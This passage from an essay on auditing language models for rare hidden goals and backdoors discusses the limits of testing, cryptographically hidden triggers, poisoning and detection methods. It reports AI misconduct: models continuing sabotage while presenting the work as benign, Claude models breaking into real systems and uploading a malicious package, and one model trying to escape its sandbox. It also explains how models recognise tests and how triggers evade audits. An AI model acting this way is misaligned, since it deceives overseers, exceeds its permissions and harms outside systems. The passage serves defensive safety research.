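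The agent can process 3 million tenders in about seven hours, but somebody has to judge whether each recommendation was honest. At ten minutes each, that takes 500,000 hours, or a year's work for about 250 people. Software could judge them more cheaply, but if it raised a false alarm once in a thousand tenders, the three real cases would be mixed in with 3,000 false ones.

The runs also have to come from real use. Three million tenders that the auditor made up are no evidence about a phrase the auditor never thought to include. Littlewood and Strigini say that any forecast from testing requires test cases that are statistically representative of what the system will meet in operation. They also knew of no way to carry a result over from one environment to another, so a bound based on this year's tenders no longer holds once the salesman starts putting the phrase into new ones.

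The amount of evidence needed grows quickly for worse harms. Suppose the company wants 95% confidence that the agent's chance of doing something catastrophic in a year is below 1%. By the rule of three, it needs 300 years of operation at the present volume without a catastrophe.

Aviation engineers faced this problem long ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours between failures. Engineers testing a single copy would wait, on average, more than 1.1 million years to see a failure. If they tested 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait 114 years.

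Butler and Finelli also asked whether fixing faults as they appear helps. In one program they examined, the failure rate per input was 98% after the first fix and less than 0.1% after the sixth. Extending that trend, they calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation standard, and that the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. Common faults appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini mention data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. An audit that finds and removes several triggers may likewise leave the rarest ones in place.

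Slow systems that engineers can test quickly are an exception. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate an expected test time of 16 days to meet the same standard. An agent that makes one huge decision a month might qualify, if the company could produce realistic decisions cheaply and judge the results. Computers have since become much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that very extensive simulated testing is now feasible. But they point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether one can trust the test set-up and the method for judging answers. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit for all systems. How much anyone can establish depends on the system and the evidence it allows.

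Some of that evidence can come from before the test. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts out completely ignorant and sees a year without failure should give only a 50% chance of a second year without failure. Any confidence beyond that must come from what the observer believed beforehand. Anthropic made this type of argument in April. Its earlier models had shown no signs of dangerous coherent goals in wide use, so it reasoned that its way of developing models probably tends not to produce such goals, including ones that appear only occasionally. It gave the argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a bigger step up in capability than earlier releases.

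Littlewood and Strigini also give a formula for such cases. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nobody knew anything about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good models in a row, the chance that the next one is bad would be about 8%. Even this figure assumes that all ten were free of rare goals, which nobody could have established by testing them.

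### Triggers that cryptography can hide

An auditor who has the model's weights could search them for the trigger instead of waiting for misconduct. Whether this can work in principle depends partly on who put the trigger there. Security researchers call a planted trigger a backdoor. The person who plants it keeps a key, the information needed to make inputs that set it off.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The dishonest firm wants to be able to get any application approved by changing it slightly. Their first result is that, if secure digital signatures exist, the firm can backdoor any classifier so that no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input on which the backdoored version differs from the original. (An efficient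 algorithm's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem.) This holds for an auditor who can only submit inputs and look at the outputs.

In their other main result, the auditor has everything, including the weights and the training data, but still no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from one that the firm trained honestly. They prove this for two fairly simple kinds of model. For classifiers trained with random Fourier features, they assume that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard, which follows if certain problems about high-dimensional lattices are hard. For a random network with one hidden layer, they assume that sparse PCA, the problem of picking out a faint pattern in noisy data, is hard.

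Nobody has proved these assumptions, but cryptographers routinely rely on similar ones. The bigger limitation is that the result for full access does not cover the way developers train large language models, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open how far it extends. Both results also apply only to backdoors that someone hid on purpose, so they give no reason to think that a trigger that arose by accident would be equally well hidden.

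The company might settle for less. It could give up on finding the phrase in advance and check each tender as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game. A defender gets a full description of a function and one input, and has to decide whether that input is a backdoor trigger. The attacker may change the function's output on at most a share ε of inputs, and needs a method that works for a trigger chosen at random. (If attackers could pick the trigger themselves, hiding it would be too easy.) They prove the following:

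- With unlimited computing power, the defender's best possible confidence is the larger of 1/2 and 1 − Θ(VC × ε). VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible a class of functions is: it is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. Θ stands for a constant factor. Defence is therefore nearly certain to work if ε is much smaller than 1/VC.
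- With limited computing power, an efficient defence exists for every class of functions that one can learn efficiently from examples. The converse is false, so defence can be possible where learning is not.
- For polynomial-size circuits, a class that covers more or less any program of reasonable size, no efficient defender does noticeably better than tossing a coin. This assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell apart two that behave identically.
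- For decision trees of polynomial size, if all inputs are equally likely, the defender needs no more time than it takes to run the tree once.

In the purchasing example ε is one in a million, so the first result guarantees a good defence only if the VC dimension is well below a million. A class of networks with billions of weights probably has a VC dimension far above that. The result on circuits is more discouraging, because the defender fails even when given the trigger. But it concerns the worst case, in which the attacker has scrambled the program as thoroughly as cryptography allows.

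Christiano and colleagues discuss how well their game fits a model that learned in training to misbehave only when it sees no sign of being in training. They doubt that ordinary training would produce anything like their scrambled circuits, though it could easily produce a network that is hard to read. They also note that nothing forces such a model's trigger to be random, which weakens the comparison. A defence that learns a cleaned-up copy of the model might relearn the bad behaviour, since a similar process produced it. However, a developer has the full training record, which the defender in the game lacks, and that might be enough to find the trigger.

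### How far does structure help?

A developer could reply that triggers are usually easier to find than all this suggests. A trigger that arose in training reflects something in the data, as the Python formatting reflected the examples of insecure code, rather than being a random string. An auditor can therefore list plausible cues and try those.

This reply is strong for single cues. Suppose the auditor lists 1,000 topics, 100 formats, 50 types of customer and 365 dates, which makes 1,515 cues, and the right cue brings out the behaviour 4.3% of the time, as the question about the maritime industry did. About 70 samples per cue would give a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. That comes to about 106,000 runs, far fewer than the 3 million runs on random tenders, and the auditor no longer has to wait for a rare cue to turn up.

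Combinations are much harder to test. If the agent misbehaves only for one topic in one format with one type of customer on one date, there are 1.8 billion possibilities. Sampling each one 70 times would take the purchasing agent about 35 years. The auditor also has to think of the right categories beforehand. The researchers who found the effect of Python formatting knew where to look because they had put the insecure code into the training data themselves.

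Reading the training data may not reveal the categories either. One possible source of misalignment that Anthropic lists is data in which every example looks harmless but an imbalance across the whole set teaches the model something bad, so a reviewer who checks the examples one at a time would pass all of them.

The reply has some theoretical support even where somebody planted the trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who only poison the training data, so that the model learns the trigger entirely from which examples come with the bad response. A training procedure that succeeds at this is a method for learning the trigger from labelled examples. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the training used can run the same procedure and recover the trigger. An attacker therefore can't use poisoning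 alone to install a trigger that is too hard to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of trigger that depended on a secret key. The attacker and the defender both succeeded with the easy kind, and both did no better than chance with the other kind, which was as hard as a known cryptographic problem. So the hidden triggers that Goldwasser and colleagues describe require an attacker with more control than Kaneko's had, such as one who can tamper with the randomness used in training.

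But the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which an auditor lacks when the trigger is rare. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't supply them and that in practice they come from adversarial testing or from investigations after an incident. If the attacker had used 500 tenders containing the phrase, the purchasing company would need about fifty days to collect as many, would lose $2.5 million in that time, and would have to be able to tell which awards were biased. The theorem is therefore more useful for working out the full extent of a trigger once some cases are known than for finding the first case.

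Structure also doesn't help when the auditor can name the trigger but can't reproduce it in a test. For example, "this tender is real" is about as simple and natural as a trigger could be, but a tender invented for a test doesn't satisfy it.

### When the trigger is real use

One version of the purchasing agent favours the supplier only when it is confident that a tender is genuine. Tests that it recognises as tests therefore never contain the trigger, so running 3 million of them gives no better evidence than running ten. The rule of three doesn't apply, because these tests don't represent real use, where the agent can be confident that a tender is genuine.

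The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, faced this problem in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (2026). It placed four Claude models in 297 scenarios as research agents inside an AI company. The scenarios varied in the research's purpose and method, and in whether the research threatened the continued operation of the model under test. The models carried out each task from start to finish without human help. Language models then graded the records for sabotage, and people reviewed the graders' findings.

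None of the four models (Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) sabotaged the research unprompted. The graders flagged a few cases, but UK AISI attributed these to grading errors. If the 297 scenarios are treated as independent draws, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of unprompted sabotage in similar situations. Even this modest claim assumes that the models would have behaved the same way in real work.

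The institute also ran a continuation test like the one described earlier, in which each model took over work that another model had begun to sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. When Mythos Preview continued after a history that included reasoning about sabotage, its visible output contradicted its reasoning in 65% of cases by presenting the work as benign. The figure for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 was 5–8%. So behaviour that never appeared in 297 scenarios appeared once the context changed. These contexts were artificial, though, and UK AISI doesn't know how continuing sabotage relates to starting it.

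When asked, all four models could reliably tell the test scenarios from records of real use. This doesn't show that they did so unasked, or that it changed what they did. The scenarios also differed from ordinary work in subject, so a model might have sorted them by topic without noticing anything artificial. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), an earlier study of Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, helps to separate these explanations. When UK AISI ran ordinary coding tasks in its test environment, the models did little better than chance at telling them from real coding sessions. But Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 could distinguish sabotage tests from real use if asked.

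UK AISI concluded that it had removed most of the clues in the environment, but not those in the task. The task clues may be hard to remove because a sabotage test has to offer an opportunity for sabotage, and a model may have learned that such convenient opportunities mostly occur in tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports at least one case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

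How much this weakens an audit depends on how often the model mistakes a test for real use. If the purchasing agent mistook 1% of test tenders for real ones, a 10,000-run audit would contain about 100 cases in which its goal was active, and the auditor would have a good chance of noticing. If the rate were one in a million, the audit would have about a 1% chance of containing any such case, the same as with the phrase. An agent that didn't favour the supplier whenever it was unsure a tender was real could lower the rate further, though it would also miss some real chances to do so.

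Researchers can estimate how often a model makes such mistakes by showing it records of tests and real use and asking which is which. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) does this with 413 records from tests and 333 from real use. But the model's answers may not match the judgement it acts on, especially if it has a reason to appear unsuspecting. A model might also deliberately act on its goal only rarely, in tests and real use alike, so that even an audit it mistook for real work would probably find nothing.

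## What can be learned about a rare goal without trying every trigger?

An auditor who can't try every trigger can still look for indirect evidence of a rare goal. Inputs that resemble the trigger may slightly raise the chance of misconduct, the network's internal state may look unusual, or the model may learn the misconduct suspiciously fast. Once the model is in use, the auditor can also search records of its use. Most of these methods require the auditor to know something beforehand, and each would miss some kinds of rare goal.

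### Forecasting from near misses

If the purchasing agent recommends the right firm in a test, the auditor records a pass, whether the chance of a biased recommendation was one in a hundred or one in a billion. But a language model computes a probability for every token it might write next, so an auditor who can see those probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular answer without waiting for the model to give it.

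Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such elicitation probabilities to forecast failures over up to a thousand times as many queries as they test. Their method works like this:

1. Take a sample of, say, 1,000 queries from the same source as real use, and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Turn each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
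3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line through them: ln(share of queries that score at least this high) = a × score + b.
4. Extend the line to shares too small to appear in the sample. The score that one query in 100,000 reaches is the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries.
5. Turn that score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three standard distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, for which the line is roughly straight.

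Suppose the company measures the chance of a biased recommendation on each of 1,000 tenders. The chance is at least one in 10,000 for the worst 1% of tenders and one in 1,000 for the single worst. As powers of ten, these chances have exponents of −4 and −3, so the exponent shrinks to three-quarters of its size between the worst tender in 100 and the worst in 1,000. If it keeps shrinking at that rate with each tenfold increase, it will be −2.25 for the worst of 10,000 tenders, which is a chance of about 0.6%, and −1.27 for the worst of a million, or about 5%. The company therefore has reason to expect some biased recommendations even if it has not seen any.

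Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions meant to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

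Another experiment by Jones and colleagues is closer to a search for triggers. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecast for the worst set of instructions was off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 points when no instructions in the sample had made the misaligned answer the more likely one. A model's choice between two written options may be a poor guide to what it does in open-ended work. Wu and Hilton (2024) had studied a narrower problem, which Jones and colleagues describe as estimating how often a model that always picks its most likely token would produce one specific token on artificial prompts.

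This approach suits the purchasing agent that lapses at random. Its elicitation probability is one in a million on every tender, which is too low to notice in 1,000 runs but can still be computed.

Extrapolating from the highest scores fails for the agent whose bias is triggered by one phrase. A sample of 1,000 tenders will almost certainly not contain the phrase, and if no other wording affects the agent's scoring, the ten highest scores are unrelated to the trigger. A line fitted to them would not reveal that the probability of bias jumps to one on a single tender in a million. The forecast would be more useful if similar phrases also made bias a little more likely. Like the rule of three, it also assumes that future queries come from the same source as the sample.

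### Test models with planted goals

An auditor can check a forecast by collecting more queries. A finding that a model has no hidden goal is harder to check, because nobody has a list of the hidden goals of ordinary models. Researchers therefore train a hidden goal into test models and score auditors on whether they find it.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), one side trained models with hidden objectives and the other tried to find them with varying amounts of access. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that methods that examined the network's internals could recover the objectives, but direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions.

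Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a benchmark of 56 models with planted behaviours. They planted each of 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a secret loyalty to a country, in four versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For each behaviour, two versions learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. All 56 models then had further training to stop them from confessing.

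The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 that could chat with the target and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeded if any was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many different openings for the target to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. Most of the gain came from models that had learned from documents, where the tool's success rate was above 80%. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from conversations.

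Which behaviors the agent found also depended on its tools. With chat alone, it identified an exaggerated concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. When it could also read the results of Petri, a program that plays out test scenarios with a model, it found the concern for animals in 37 runs and the deference in 41. Sometimes a tool produced good evidence that the agent ignored or misread, so a more capable investigator might do better with the same tools.

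The auditing agent reliably found behaviours like flattery, which appear in ordinary replies. In an investigation of this size, the auditor would almost certainly never show the purchasing agent a tender containing the phrase, so it would have to base its ten guesses on cases where the purchasing agent worked honestly.

Lamerton and Roger's test models are the most similar to the purchasing agent. Lamerton and Roger trained three sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model to encourage users to commit extreme acts, such as political violence, that would benefit one politician, but only if the user already held extreme views that favoured that politician. The models did this in about 70% of conversations that met this condition, and in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user had no such views or favoured someone else.

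They then tried five kinds of black-box audit, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. Auditors started with one of three levels of knowledge: that the model might have a hidden objective, that it might have a secret loyalty, or what kind of user brought the loyalty out but not which politician it favoured. At these levels, the three models and a fourth variant gave 1,800 answers, and a check by hand found none that truly exposed the loyalty. When auditors knew the politician, the best technique exposed the loyalty in 17% of answers, but most techniques did much worse.

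Knowing who benefits from the goal was more useful than knowing the circumstances that trigger it. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing plausible beneficiaries and conditions in pairs, but with 100 of each and 20 conversations per pair, an auditor would need 200,000 conversations. The auditor would also need a version of the model without the loyalty training for comparison. Even without that training, the smallest Qwen model produced loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations when the auditing program was given both the politician and the condition.

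Reading the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random training conversations by how concerning they were. When one in eight training conversations came from the attack, five of the seven with the highest rating were from the attack. When one in 32 did, one of the three with the highest rating was. These counts are small, but one suspicious conversation is enough to start an investigation. The method only works if the harmful examples look harmful and are common enough for a sample to include one.

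### Looking inside the model

At each token, a language model's internal state is a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers can train a second, simpler network to break that list into features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can recognise, such as legal language or a refusal. An auditor could then look for a feature for favouring the supplier.

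The difficulty is that a model has tens of thousands of features and most are harmless. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, reduce the search by comparing the model with others. They learn one shared set of features from four reference models and use it to reconstruct the internal state of the model under audit as well as they can. They then take what is left:

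residual = internal state − reconstruction from the shared features

They learn a second set of features from the residual alone. The residual should exclude most of what the reference models share, so anything peculiar to this model should be easier to see.

Wu and Che planted three harmless objectives, such as promoting an imaginary brand of dessert, in a Mistral model and a Qwen model. In all six runs they reported, the planted objective was the top-ranked feature in the residual. They could also reduce the planted behaviour to zero by intervening on the mechanism while the model was running. Two standard methods they retrained on Mistral for comparison did not rank the objective first.

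But the features come from text that the auditor runs through the model. If none of that text contains the phrase, the computation that skews the purchasing agent's scores never runs, and the most the auditor could find in the residual is a trace of whatever checks for the phrase. The method could also miss a goal that the reference models share, because the shared features would account for it.

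Internal tools helped less when Sheshadri and colleagues gave them to their investigator. On models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. One tool, which pushed the target's internal state towards honesty, reduced the overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%.

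### Teaching the model what one suspects

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, look for a hidden behaviour by trying to teach it. They train a model briefly on blatant examples of the behaviour, without any trigger, and allow the training to change only a random fraction of the adjustable weights, typically 3–25%. A model that already behaves this way in some hidden context should need less change to do it openly. They measure this as a ratio:

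recovered elicitability = score after limited training ÷ score after unrestricted training

The score is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after training. It distinguishes models with the hidden behaviour from models without it only when the training can change an intermediate number of weights. If the training can change every weight, both kinds of model learn the behaviour, and if it can change too few, neither does.

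The first five test models from Kane and colleagues had a realistic trigger. Each misbehaved, for instance by leaving out safety warnings, only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers. The researchers tried ten ways to get the models to reveal this, with 100 answers each, but could not tell the models from well-behaved controls. Limited training with 5% of the weights separated all five from their controls.

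They then tested AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3-14B. They first checked that each model showed its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to bring it out, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model. Seven of 13 models passed. The method separated all seven from the original, even though the training examples were only related to the planted behaviour.

One of the six models that failed the check was trained to subtly favour Russian interests, and it resembles the purchasing agent more than the others do. The check was reasonable, since a method can't detect a behaviour that isn't there. But a model may also fail because its behaviour is rarely elicited, and we can infer little about rarely expressed goals from the method's success on the other seven.

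The purchasing company could use the method to search for the favoured supplier instead of the trigger phrase. It could train copies of the agent to favour each supplier in turn and check whether they learned to favour one of them unusually easily. With 500 suppliers, that would take 500 short training runs, compared with testing 10⁵⁰ phrases. But the company would already have to suspect favouritism, and it still wouldn't know the phrase afterwards. The method could also produce false alarms, and Kane and colleagues have not established how often. If 5% of innocent suppliers looked suspicious, the company would have about 25 false leads and one real one.

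### Traces in honest answers

The careful cashier and the separate fragment differ in what goes on during honest work. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) describes a way to look for evidence of what goes on then. Amram told a model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity at the moment, and so should be helpful and honest. The model then answered everyday moral questions, such as what to do about getting too much change from a cashier. Amram removed every answer that looked suspicious and tried to distinguish the rest from answers the same model gave without the secret instruction.

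To do so, Amram used the base model, which is the version before its training as an assistant. It computes how likely each answer is after a description of a secretly harmful assistant, and how likely the same answer is after a neutral description:

evidence = ln P(answer given the harmful description) − ln P(answer given the neutral description)

One answer is usually weak evidence, so Amram added up the evidence from 30 answers. When sets of 30 from each version of the model are compared, the secretly harmful version's set has the higher total 94% of the time. The assistant model itself and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did no better than guessing when Amram asked them to judge the answers.

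If the purchasing agent is like the cashier, its honest recommendations might carry a similar trace, and the company could look for it without knowing the phrase. If the goal is inactive outside the ten biased tasks, there would be nothing to find. This is the only method here that directly tests for the difference between those two cases, but the experiment is far from showing that it would work for a rare goal. The secret intention wasn't rare, because it was in the instructions for every answer. In separate tests that did offer an opportunity for harm, the model with the secret instruction was no more harmful than usual. Amram may therefore have detected the effect of an instruction on the model's style rather than a goal it would act on. The auditor also has to guess the right description, and finding no trace could mean that the trace was too faint to detect.

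### Searching the records

Records of real use contain the triggers the model met, including ones no auditor thought of, but misconduct in them can be hard to recognise. In September 2026, Anthropic published a study of the incidents mentioned earlier, in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic's first scan had found three of the incidents but missed some records that also involved internet access. A fourth incident later turned up in those records.

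Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million records, including safety tests, training runs and the logs of sub-agents. The first stage flagged 9.2 million records, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

This is good evidence that break-ins like these were rare in the records, but weaker evidence about how many the search would miss. A search that caught only half of all such incidents would still catch a given four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic designed this one with the known cases in mind. It also could not find misconduct that left no sign of internet access, so the first stage would have passed over the purchasing agent's biased reports if they had been among the records.

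A model's reasoning can also mislead a reviewer who reads it. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when the record included the reasoning, but about half when the reasoning was removed.

The purchasing company might find the bias more easily by adding up results than by reading them one at a time. Suppose the favoured supplier deserves to win 1,000 tenders a day. Ten extra wins would be invisible on any single day, because the daily count varies by about 32 by chance. Over a year, the supplier would win 3,650 more tenders than it should, while chance would account for only about 600. The company would need an independent estimate of how many tenders the supplier deserved to win, accurate to well under 1%, but it wouldn't need to know the trigger phrase or catch a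 single biased report. This works because the agent has one steady aim, and misconduct that benefited a different firm each time would not add up to anything noticeable.

### Telling a goal from a mistake

An incident alone doesn't show whether the model had a bad goal. Mythos 5's task was to break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of text. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The upload looks like a mistake if the model did it only because it believed this was all a simulation, but it looks worse if the model would have done it anyway.

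Anthropic tested this by editing the evidence in the record at the point where the model was about to commit to the upload, then rerunning the model many times from there. When researchers added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine-looking certificate details, the model wrote that its target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. But it went ahead with the upload about 45% of the time with or without those signs.

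The researchers then added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet. The model never went ahead with the original upload after that, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Its belief about the target therefore affected what it did, but only certainty that the target was real made it stop. The results don't fit an innocent mistake, which should have become less common as the evidence against it grew, or a goal of causing harm, which should have persisted after the line was added. Anthropic describes the misconduct as recklessness and biased reasoning in pursuit of the assigned task.

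The model could also interpret the evidence correctly. When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly did so for about 1%. The model's tendency to continue what it was already doing seems to have been part of the problem. Reminding it which systems were in scope made it stop 90% of the time if the reminder came last, but only 40% if it had taken three more turns since.

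The same kind of test gave different results for two other incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It already knew the company was real, and adding more proof of that barely changed how often it acted against the company in reruns (about 67%, compared with 69% before). A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero, so the important belief was about permission. The third model, an internal research model, had stopped when it recognised a real company's name. On reruns from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, and never when the researchers replaced the name with a fictional one.

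The purchasing company could do something similar once it had one biased tender. Perhaps the agent gives the supplier extra points because it mistakes the phrase for a real quality certificate. To test this, the company could add a line saying that the certificate has expired. If the agent then scored the supplier fairly, the bias was probably a mistake about the phrase. If it found some other reason to prefer the same supplier, that would be evidence of a goal. The company could also move the phrase to a rival's offer and see which supplier the agent favors.

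These tests are limited because the edited record still contains everything the model did before the edit, so the model may just be continuing what it was doing. Asking the model isn't reliable either. In 13% of its answers to one question, Mythos 5 admitted that it might be causing real harm. That rose to 27% when the question came with an assurance that the operators wouldn't read the answer. Two tools that Anthropic used to interpret the model's internal state weakly suggested unspoken doubts, but Anthropic considers those results inconclusive. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something.

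### Do planted goals resemble real ones?

Finding a planted goal shows that a method can work, but not how often it would find a goal that nobody planted. In AuditBench, the same 14 behaviours were much easier to find when the models had learned them from documents, so the scores depend heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviours. Nobody knows which kind of planting, if any, resembles the way goals arise in ordinary training.

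Accidental goals might be easier to find than deliberately trained ones, because nobody has trained the model to keep them narrow. Lamerton and Roger's loyal models were so selective because their training included many near misses in which the right response was to refuse. A version trained without the near misses also encouraged extreme acts in 22% of conversations where the user lacked the relevant views, and in 19% of those about a different politician. Nobody prepares such examples for an accidental goal, so it might also appear in situations where an auditor would notice it. But ordinary training could narrow a goal too, because if the developer penalises it wherever it shows, it may survive only in situations nobody checked.

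Some direct evidence comes from behaviours that nobody planted. Kane and colleagues tried limited training on Google's Gemma 3, which tends to express distress after several rounds of conversation, and on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. In the Qwen model, training limited to 5% of the adjustable weights recovered 64% of the effect of unrestricted training for false claims about code. It recovered nothing for angry outbursts or recommending hard drugs, which other researchers had not found in the model in a large prompt search. Wu and Che found a group of features in Qwen 2.5 connected with emergency powers and law-and-order arguments, and could change the model's political answers by adjusting them. These results are encouraging, but none of the behaviours is clearly a goal. Other researchers had also already identified the behaviours that Kane and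 colleagues looked for, and Wu and Che's finding only shows how Qwen differs from four other models.

The Claude incidents are a harder case, and the audits before release missed the misconduct. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within its permitted scope and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. When it later built one, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. In other kinds of software work, the model tried to get out of its restricted environment in 59% of runs. The misconduct was therefore common under conditions the audits had not covered. The percentages may be too high, since the automated auditor was trying to provoke misconduct. In every harmful run, the model also believed, this time correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake.

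How much a clean audit lowers the estimated risk of a hidden goal depends on how often the audit catches that kind of goal. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a hidden goal. If the audit would catch 58% of such goals, as the best AuditBench tool did, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.4%. If it would catch only 17%, the best rate for the secret loyalties even when the auditors knew the politician, the chance is still about 0.8%. A second method helps only if it can find goals that the first one misses. Two methods that each miss 42% of goals would together miss about 18% if their failures were independent, but a trigger phrase that never appears in the test material could make both fail.

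## How does the choice of owner change what an audit must show?

A clean audit might halve the estimated chance of a hidden goal or barely change it. Whether that is enough depends on what the developer wants to show. A developer can set this out in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case starts from a main claim, and each of the four candidate owners leads to a different one. For the purchasing agent, they look like this:

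| Owner of the goal | What the audit has to show | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | No tender makes the agent favour a supplier | One biased award that recurs when someone reruns the tender |
| A fragment | Any fragment that favours a supplier is rare, isolated and weak | A trigger that outsiders can spread, a biased award that leads to others, or a triggered agent that uses new powers for the supplier |
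| Single computations | Expected losses, added up over all tenders, stay below a limit | An estimate above the limit |
| The deployed system | The company catches and reverses biased awards in time | A kind of biased award that reviewers miss or catch too late |

Suppose the company tests the agent on 3 million real tenders and has people check every award. They find one biased award, and it recurs every time they rerun that tender.

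If the claim is that no tender triggers the goal, this single award refutes it. If the claim is about a fragment, the award doesn't yet count against it, since one in 3 million is rare, and the company now has a trigger it can use to test the other two conditions. If the claim is about expected losses, finding one biased award in 3 million instead of none raises the 95% upper bound from ten a day, or $50,000, to about 16 a day, or $79,000. If the claim is that the company catches biased awards in time, the award supports it, because the reviewers caught this one.

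A developer that chooses the goal's owner after seeing an audit's results can nearly always find a claim that the results don't refute. It can first say that the model has no such goal, then that only a fragment has it, then that the fragment does little harm, and finally that reviewers would catch it anyway. Each claim might be true, but each needs different evidence, and the audit was probably designed to test the first. Thezvi similarly expects that if a model technically crosses a risk threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find a way to ignore the event. The remedy is to write down, before the audit begins, the claim and the finding that would refute it.

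### Showing that no context brings the goal out

Testing can refute the claim about the whole model but can't establish it, because there are too many inputs to try. A developer that wants to attribute the goal to the model must therefore weaken the claim or support it another way.

One option is to limit which inputs the audit's claim covers. In a discussion of *Eliciting bad contexts* on the Alignment Forum, a commenter grants that an AI in a bad enough state could cause a catastrophe, but thinks it is still meaningful to say that the AI is unlikely to get there "of its own accord", on inputs that nobody chose in order to provoke it. For the purchasing company, such a claim would exclude tenders into which the salesman slips the phrase. The company could then use clean runs to bound how often the AI reaches a bad state on the remaining inputs, but it would need a separate argument that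 no outsider will find the phrase.

An audit could instead show that the model could not do the harm even if it tried. This is especially useful for rare goals because a fragment runs on the same weights as the rest of the model, so a limit on what the whole model can do also limits every fragment, including those nobody has found.

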